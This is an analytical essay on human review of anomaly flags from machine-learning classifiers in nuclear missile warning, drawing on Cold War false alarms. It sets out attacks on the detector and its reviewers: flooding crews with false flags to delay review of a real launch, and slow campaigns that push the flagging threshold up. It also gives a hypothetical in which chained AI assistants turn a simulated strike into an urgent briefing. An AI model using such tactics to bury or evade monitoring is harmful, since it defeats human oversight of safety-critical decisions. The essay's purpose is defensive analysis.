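Tedesco and Aickelin preferred throttling, which limits how many alerts reach the analyst. Their filter gains tokens at a steady rate, up to a maximum. Each alert uses one token, and the filter blocks alerts that arrive when no tokens are left. They tested it on a recorded flood of about 7,300 packets a second from a hacking contest. Each filter let through 2 alerts a second, plus a burst of up to 20. Throttling cut the number of alerts from 300,741 to 696.

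The researchers acknowledge that simple throttling can discard the alert for the real attack and so help the attacker hide it. They therefore used a map of the steps an intruder could take through the network to give each kind of attack its own filter, so that a flood of one kind of alert would not block another. Each filter also counted the alerts it held back. The researchers measured the number of alerts and the computing time, but not how many real attacks the filters hid.

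This solution would be hard to apply to a warning detector. An intrusion alert includes the name of the attack it matched, so software can group alerts by type. A flag from an OOD detector indicates only that the input is unusual, and nobody can list all the unusual things that might matter. Software could group similar flags, but an attacker might make the false ones resemble the real one.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an attack on human operators' attention. The attacker mixes real attacks with feints, which take few resources to produce and are meant only to trigger alerts. In one example, repeated failed logins keep the operators of a nuclear power plant busy while the attacker slowly changes a reactor's temperature. In the model, operators become less efficient once more than a certain number of alerts arrive during an inspection. They may also abandon one alert for a newer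 one, and a response comes too late if it exceeds a time limit.

Huang and Zhu's defence makes some alerts less noticeable, for example by removing the sound, so that the operator can finish the current inspection. Software learns from the operator's past responses how many alerts to mute. In simulations, this reduced the risk from alert-flooding attacks by up to 20%, a figure that depends on how well the model describes people. Even 20% is a modest gain for a defence designed specifically for this problem. Operators are also less likely to inspect muted alerts, and one of those may be the real attack.

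### A queue with three reviewers

A flood of flags could quickly overwhelm a warning crew. Suppose three reviewers each take two minutes to examine a flag, so together they clear 1.5 a minute. If an attacker triggers 10 flags a minute for ten minutes, the crew clears 15 of the 100 and has a backlog of 85. If they work through the flags in order, the last one waits 85 ÷ 1.5, or about 57 minutes, while by Sankaran's figures a missile takes at most 35 minutes to arrive.

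The real event could arrive at any point during the flood. The table shows how long its flag would wait for different arrival times.

| Arrival after the flood begins | Flags already waiting | Wait for review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 17 | 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | about 42 | 28 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 85 | 57 minutes |

A flag that arrived four and a half minutes into this flood, when the attacker had caused only about 45 flags, would wait in the queue for 25 minutes. That is all the time available for a decision in Falcone and colleagues' 30-minute case.

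The crew may also have to handle ordinary false positives. If these arrive at one a minute, the crew can normally keep up, but can handle only one more flag every two minutes. If an attacker causes more than that, the queue grows. If a flood left a backlog of 85 flags, the crew would need 170 minutes to clear it, because most of their work would go on new flags.

Changing the order of review helps only if the attacker doesn't expect it. If the crew always takes the newest flag first, the attacker can launch at the start of the flood and cause false flags afterwards. The real flag could then wait more than an hour. If the crew picks at random, a real flag that arrives at the end of the flood has an 18% chance of being reviewed within ten minutes and a 44% chance within 25. Reviewing the inputs with the highest estimated probability of attack first would speed up review of an undisguised launch,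 but would send a well-disguised one to the back of the queue.

Limiting the flow to 1.5 flags a minute would prevent a backlog, but only about 15% of the flags would reach the crew. If software chose them at random, the real one would have an 85% chance of being left out. Raising the threshold τ would carry a similar risk, because more of the suspicious inputs would skip review. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't cause missed alerts, but the crew would need 20 people to keep up with this flood, and 40 if the attacker doubled it.

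Reviewers could also work faster, but to keep up, each of the three would have to spend 18 seconds on a flag instead of two minutes. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious sensor fault, but an attacker who understood the crew's work would try to cause flags that take longer to review. These figures are invented, but any crew sized for a normal workload would struggle with several times as many flags.

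### What could an attacker gain?

An attacker might trigger a flood of flags to hide a real launch. The launch would not have to avoid being flagged, as long as nobody examined its flag in time. Human review may also be less reliable after a flag. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports a medical experiment in which clinicians who knew that an AI had abstained overlooked more real findings.

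An attacker might only want to cause delay. If losing ten minutes would prevent the other side from deciding in time, the attacker doesn't need to hide its launch until the missiles land. Delay would do the most harm to a country that plans to launch on warning.

A slower campaign of a few false flags a day would never create a queue, but over months the crew might come to expect that every flag is false and start dismissing them. The campaign could also raise the threshold. Suppose operators regularly reset it so that the system flags 1,000 of the last million inputs. If an attacker causes 900 inputs with very high scores, only 100 flags remain for everything else. The threshold then rises until about one ordinary input in 10,000 exceeds it, instead of one in 1,000, and a disguised launch could score higher without being flagged. Operators could avoid this by setting the threshold using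 old data they trust, but those data would become less representative as sensors changed.

Finally, an attacker might trigger flags to cause alarm. A crew could interpret a burst of flags as an attack on the warning system, and therefore as preparation for a nuclear strike. The two sides in a crisis would have little reason to do this, but a third party might.

### Reasons to doubt that anyone would try it

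A sudden flood of flags would alert the crew that something was wrong. If a crew normally sees a few flags an hour, it would notice ten a minute at once. It could report the flood without examining each flag, and its commanders could call in more people and pay closer attention to other sensors. A flood therefore probably wouldn't hide an attack completely. It could still cause delay, because the crew wouldn't know whether the cause was an attack, a failing satellite or a faulty software update. A slow campaign wouldn't alert the crew in this way, because it never produces an unusual number of flags in one day.

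Radar also limits what a flood can hide. Radars can still track a missile once it comes over the horizon, even with a queue of infrared flags waiting, and a crew that sees a radar track can ignore the queue. The attacker would then gain only the minutes between the launch and the first radar contact, unless the flood affected both kinds of data, or the same people or detector had to check both.

Access is probably the biggest practical obstacle. In the experiments by Chen's team, the attacker could change every pixel of every image. Doing this to a warning system would require breaking in, and an intruder who controlled the data stream could do more damage by replaying a recording of a quiet sky, which would raise no flags. Flooding makes more sense for an intruder who can add or disturb data but can't remove the signal of a real launch. An attacker outside the network would have to create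 many unusual events within view of the sensors in a short time. This wouldn't take the precision of a good disguise, but so much activity would be hard to hide. In Huang and Zhu's simulations too, the most destructive floods took more resources than the attacker could sustain.

The risk of provoking a nuclear attack should deter most states from interfering with another country's missile warning, since that country could assume it was about to be attacked. A state that had already decided to strike first would have much less reason to hold back, and it would also gain the most from hiding a launch or delaying the response. Deterrence therefore makes floods less likely in peacetime, but it may fail in the rare case of a real attack, which the warning system exists to detect.

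These obstacles don't prevent an accidental flood. A new batch of satellites, a software update or an unusual natural event could make thousands of harmless inputs look unfamiliar at the same time. The crew would face the same queue and take just as long to reach a real launch. Operators could prepare for both cases by adding artificial flags to recorded data in an exercise and measuring the flag rate at which the crew starts to fall behind.

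## What can human reviewers do with a flag in the minutes available?

Crews have only minutes to review a flag, even when it is the only one. In three Cold War false alarms, officers reached the right answer in about that time, mainly by checking whether other sensors showed the same attack. They had no machine-learning classifier or detector, so these cases show how people handle a doubtful warning, which is similar to a flag but not identical.

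### How often crews faced doubtful warnings

Around 1980, the American system compared the heat its satellites detected with the signatures of known Soviet missiles. Other things can look similar, and the system had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. When a detection needed explaining, duty officers at four command posts discussed it in a call known as a missile display conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on an investigation by two US senators, lists 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Over the same 18 months, officers held another 147 because a detection might have been a threat to North America, but none was an attack. Officers therefore held about seven conferences a day, including one about a possible threat every three or four days.

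Four of these events led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, which brings in senior officers. In October 1979 a radar registered an old rocket body falling from orbit as a launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The other two were the false alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The US General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, puts the event below this level. Officers had never called the highest conference, which includes the president.

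### November 1979: exercise data

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated mass attack entered NORAD's live warning system, which automatically passed them to other command centers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the event in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The NORAD staff couldn't tell at once that the attack was false. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, and the simulation's designers had meant the data to look real.

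Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed things that didn't fit. They received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computer. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches and the radars no submarine missiles. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute.

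According to Brown, the officers made their final judgment less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gives less than six, as Brown did, but it was meant to reassure allies and Brown was reassuring a president, so the longer figure deserves some weight. By either account, the officers finished well before an intercontinental missile could have arrived, but a missile from a nearby submarine might have arrived first.

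### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

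NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A failing chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real launch, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. According to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive, the lack of sensor detections made officers suspect a false alarm from the beginning. Even so, 32 minutes passed between the first false display and the end of the threat assessment conference, slightly longer than the flight time of an intercontinental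 missile, which is about 30 minutes.

The false display returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After the incident, under most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Brzezinski, 1980) describes a permanent secure telephone link between the command centers as a way to override false computer warnings faster.

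Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked. But they noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. The events of June 1980 don't answer that question. It matters because a real launch could come while the crew is still trying to explain an earlier flag. Exercise planners could test this by following a false display with a simulated attack.

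### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Most of what is known about the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 comes from the later recollections of Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge that night. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), a satellite reported one missile from a base in Montana and then four more. Petrov had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his interview with the Washington Post, says he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess.

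He gave several reasons. His briefings had led him to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles were too few. He also distrusted the system, which had entered service before it was ready and whose software he spent most of his time adjusting. Finally, the ground radars showed nothing.

The lack of radar confirmation may have been weaker evidence than it sounds. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes after the satellite did. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radars might have detected nothing even in a real attack, because the missiles might not yet have risen above their horizon. His judgment that five missiles were too few for a real attack was also a guess about strategy, and an enemy who knew that Soviet officers reasoned this way could have begun with five.

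The American errors of 1979 and 1980 entered the system after the sensors, so officers could identify them by checking the sensors' own data. The Soviet error was already in the satellite's data. Closer study of that data might have shown that the bright spots were odd, but the spots would still have been there. This made it a harder case for a human reviewer, and the decision depended more on one person's hunch than in the American cases.

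### How likely is a flag to be true?

Suppose that a warning classifier handles 100 events a day and an adversary manipulates one event in ten years. The detector flags 95% of manipulated events and 1% of ordinary ones. Ten years bring 365,000 events, and therefore about 3,650 false flags and, on average, 0.95 true ones. The chance that any given flag is true is

0.95 / (3,650 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026%,

or about 1 in 3,800.

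One flag a day is a light workload, but the difficulty is that reviewers would come to expect every flag to be false. Someone who examined every flag for three years would see about 1,100 false ones and probably no true ones. Dismissing them all without looking would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. For a flag to have an even chance of being true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 384,000 ordinary events. No detector tested on photographs has come close to demonstrating a rate that low.

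On the one day in ten years when an adversary manipulates an event, the crew should expect about one true flag and one false one, which is very different from the average. If the crew knew it was that day, they would take both flags seriously. Political intelligence can give a hint, and NORAD does assess warnings against the international situation, but an adversary planning a surprise would try to make that day look like any other.

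In these figures, a flag counts as true only if someone manipulated the input. A flag on an unfamiliar but genuine missile would count as false, although the crew would badly need to see it. Reviewers would therefore be wrong to assume that a "false" flag is safe to ignore.

### Too little trust in flags, too much in labels

Computer-security analysts are the closest large group of people who work under such odds. *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (Moran, 2026) cites surveys in which a typical company's detection system produces 10,000 or more alerts a day, over half of them false, and 64% of security teams say they are overwhelmed by false positives. Analysts respond by ignoring alerts, switching off the rules that cause them or passing them to colleagues. The surveys record how analysts describe their work and don't measure how many attacks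 they miss as a result.

Moran's remedy is to rank the alerts. Each gets a priority of

c + κσ log₁₀ h,

where c is the severity of the suspected attack, σ the uncertainty about that severity, h the reliability of the detection (from just above 0 to 1) and κ a number that sets how strongly to penalize doubt. In tests on two public collections of network traffic, the ranking held up better than simpler ones when the detector got worse, scoring 0.996 out of 1 against 0.822.

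For missile warning, the formula would put the wrong cases last. With κ = 1, a suspected attack with severity 9, uncertainty 3 and reliability 0.1 gets a priority of 9 − 3 = 6. A less severe one with severity 7, uncertainty 1 and reliability 0.9 gets about 6.95, so it would be reviewed first. An unfamiliar missile would produce a severe but unreliable alert like the first. A warning crew that gets one flag a day doesn't need to rank flags, but it would need some such rule if many arrived at once.

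Warning crews also handle far fewer alerts than security analysts and train for a single event, and fixed procedures can force them to act whatever they believe. In June 1980, the controller sent crews to the bombers even though NORAD had seen nothing. The analysts' habit of ignoring alerts may therefore not carry over directly. But after the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser who specialized in Soviet policy, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he saw a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Shulman saw the crews from a distance, though, and the Senate's figures at least show that officers kept holding the conferences.

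Conversely, a crew may trust the classifier too much when there is no flag. Falcone and colleagues argue, without measuring the effect, that rare events encourage this. A system that reports "no attack" day after day is correct each time, so operators come to think it more accurate than it is, although it has never had to detect a real attack. Falcone and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger when operators see only a verdict instead of the radar data, and they consider it especially common in the military because of training and trust in the organization.

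The same crew could develop both habits, learning to ignore flags after years of false ones and to trust the classifier's labels after years of correct "harmless" ones. Petrov resisted the second habit partly because he knew the software's flaws in detail. Operators of a trained neural network would know much less about where it fails.

### What the reviewer can see

The crew can't tell from a flag what is really happening, so the reviewer needs something else to look at, most obviously the data the classifier received. This could work very well if an attacker has made small changes of the kind that fool image classifiers. A person looking at an altered photograph of a school bus usually still sees a school bus. The changes might slightly sway someone who saw the picture for only a fraction of a second, but most people would name the object correctly if they had a few minutes.

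Infrared tracks are harder to judge by eye than photographs. A reviewer would have to compare a software-drawn plot of position and brightness with plots of other missiles, and people have almost no practice at this compared with recognizing everyday objects such as buses. A change too small to notice in the plot might also matter, for example if it shifted the apparent moment when an engine cut out. Results for photographs are therefore weak evidence of whether a crew would detect a disguised track.

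Reviewers usually won't have time to find out why the detector raised the flag. In June 1980 the officers faced a simpler fault than a neural network's error, and they still didn't find its cause during the alarm. Engineers later traced it to a chip, but Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't make the suspected chip fail again in tests. The officers could act without an explanation because they could check within minutes whether any sensor had detected a missile.

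A display based on that model would show the reviewer what each of the other sensors reports, whether that sensor is working, and when it should be able to detect the object if the object is real. It might also show which data have passed through the same software. In 1979 Brown could rely on the fact that the satellites and radars had detected nothing because he knew they were operating normally. If a radar reports nothing because an attack has already destroyed it, the lack of a report is not evidence that there is no attack.

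Modern processing may move crews away from such a display. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who complained that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". If a detector flagged the output of a classifier that merges data from all the sensors, the crew would have only minutes to separate the data by sensor again.

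If someone has falsified the data at the sensor or replayed a recording, the reviewer gets the same false data as the classifier. The reviewer then needs evidence from another source, because extra time and better training don't help.

### When a second sensor settles the matter

Independent evidence can greatly raise the probability that a flag is correct, even when that probability starts very low. Suppose, in the example above, that each further check confirms 95% of manipulated inputs and wrongly confirms 1% of ordinary ones.

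| Evidence | Chance that the input was manipulated |
|---|---|
| Flag alone | 0.026% |
| Flag and one independent check | 2.4% |
| Flag and two independent checks | 70% |
| Flag and one check, with 5% of false flags due to a shared fault | 0.4% |

Each independent check multiplies the odds by 95. If one false flag in twenty comes from a fault that also makes the second check wrong, that check multiplies the odds by only 16 (last row).

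Dual phenomenology provides this kind of evidence about whether a missile exists, but the independence can be lost after the sensors collect their data. In 1980, only the satellites and one type of radar, built to detect submarine missiles, sent data directly to all four command posts. The other sensors reported to NORAD, which passed its results on to the posts. Two posts that both saw missiles on NORAD's line therefore had only one piece of evidence. The failing chip sent the posts different numbers, which gave the officers one of their three reasons for doubt. A fault that sent every post the same number would have removed that reason.

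AI could make this mistake easier to make. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, a commentary in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarizes a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns it into a briefing, and a third uses it to propose an urgent response. The officer sees three consistent reports of one invented event, and approving them doesn't verify that it happened. The scenario is a plausible modern version of the November 1979 false alarm.

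Checking an alert against the sensors can also fail if a false alert coincides with an unrelated launch. The officers of 1979 and 1980 relied on the sensors showing no launches, but Soviet test launches were regular. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the tracks pointed elsewhere, though a few led to precautions. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a false alert during a Soviet test or a political crisis could have been much more dangerous.

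An enemy could create such a coincidence deliberately. Falcone and colleagues concede that their own proposal for slower decisions is vulnerable to a convincing false signal across several systems. An enemy has to fool both the satellites and the radars to fake an attack or to hide one completely. But an enemy who fools only the satellites still gains the minutes before the radars can see anything.

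The time reviewers have to check a flag depends on which sensor's data was flagged. In a real attack, the satellites should report first, the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars several minutes after that. A crew can therefore check at once whether a satellite detected the launch behind a flagged radar track, but has to wait for radar data to check a flagged satellite track. If the missile was fired from a submarine close to the coast, that wait may use up most of the available time. When a radar falsely reported such a launch off Oregon in October 1979, Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

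### What to do if the flag stays unresolved

Some flags will still be open when the crew has to report. Treating them as harmless would be right almost every time, but it would let an attacker hide a launch with a disguise that was merely confusing. If crews instead treated every unresolved flag as an attack, they would send false warnings up the chain several times a year, even with only one false flag a day and a small share left unresolved. Anyone could also cause a false alarm just by sending the system strange data.

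The better default is probably to proceed as if the classifier had produced no output. The crew would report an unverified detection, state which sensors had and hadn't confirmed it, and give the time by which the next sensor should confirm it or rule it out. The flag would not count as evidence for or against an attack. This lets the crew pass the warning on without overstating what is known, although senior officers may find such a report hard to use.

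Commanders could also take reversible precautions. Hart and Goldwater defend the engine starts of June 1980 on the grounds that bombers have very few minutes to escape an attack, the crews didn't take off, and sending them to war would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. The senators deny that the United States came close to nuclear war, but GAO (1985) testified to Congress that the forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

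Reversible precautions taken in response to a flag carry two risks. They can continue after the alarm is found to be false. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was following the procedure for a threat assessment conference. An adversary may also see the precautions and respond with its own. Reporters asked that year whether American alerts could set off a chain reaction with Soviet ones, and a defense official would not rule it out. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to President Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

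Bomber crews should therefore not start their engines because of a flag alone. If they responded to every flag in the example, they would run to their aircraft about once a day. Strategic Air Command's rule after June 1980 is a better model, because it required the officer to look at the direct sensor data before alerting anyone. An exception might be made if there is other evidence of attack, or if a second sensor would report too late to save the bombers.

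The default matters less if the country doesn't have to decide before the missiles land. Falcone and colleagues favor "decide-under-attack", a policy proposed by Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. The president could order a delayed strike that would go ahead even if he or she were killed, and cancel it if the warning proved false. A crew could then leave a flag open until radar or an explosion settled it. The policy relies on enough weapons surviving a first strike, which Falcone and colleagues think likely for the United States, and on a cancellation getting through. A country with fewer weapons, or less confidence that they would survive, would still need its crews to resolve the flag in time.
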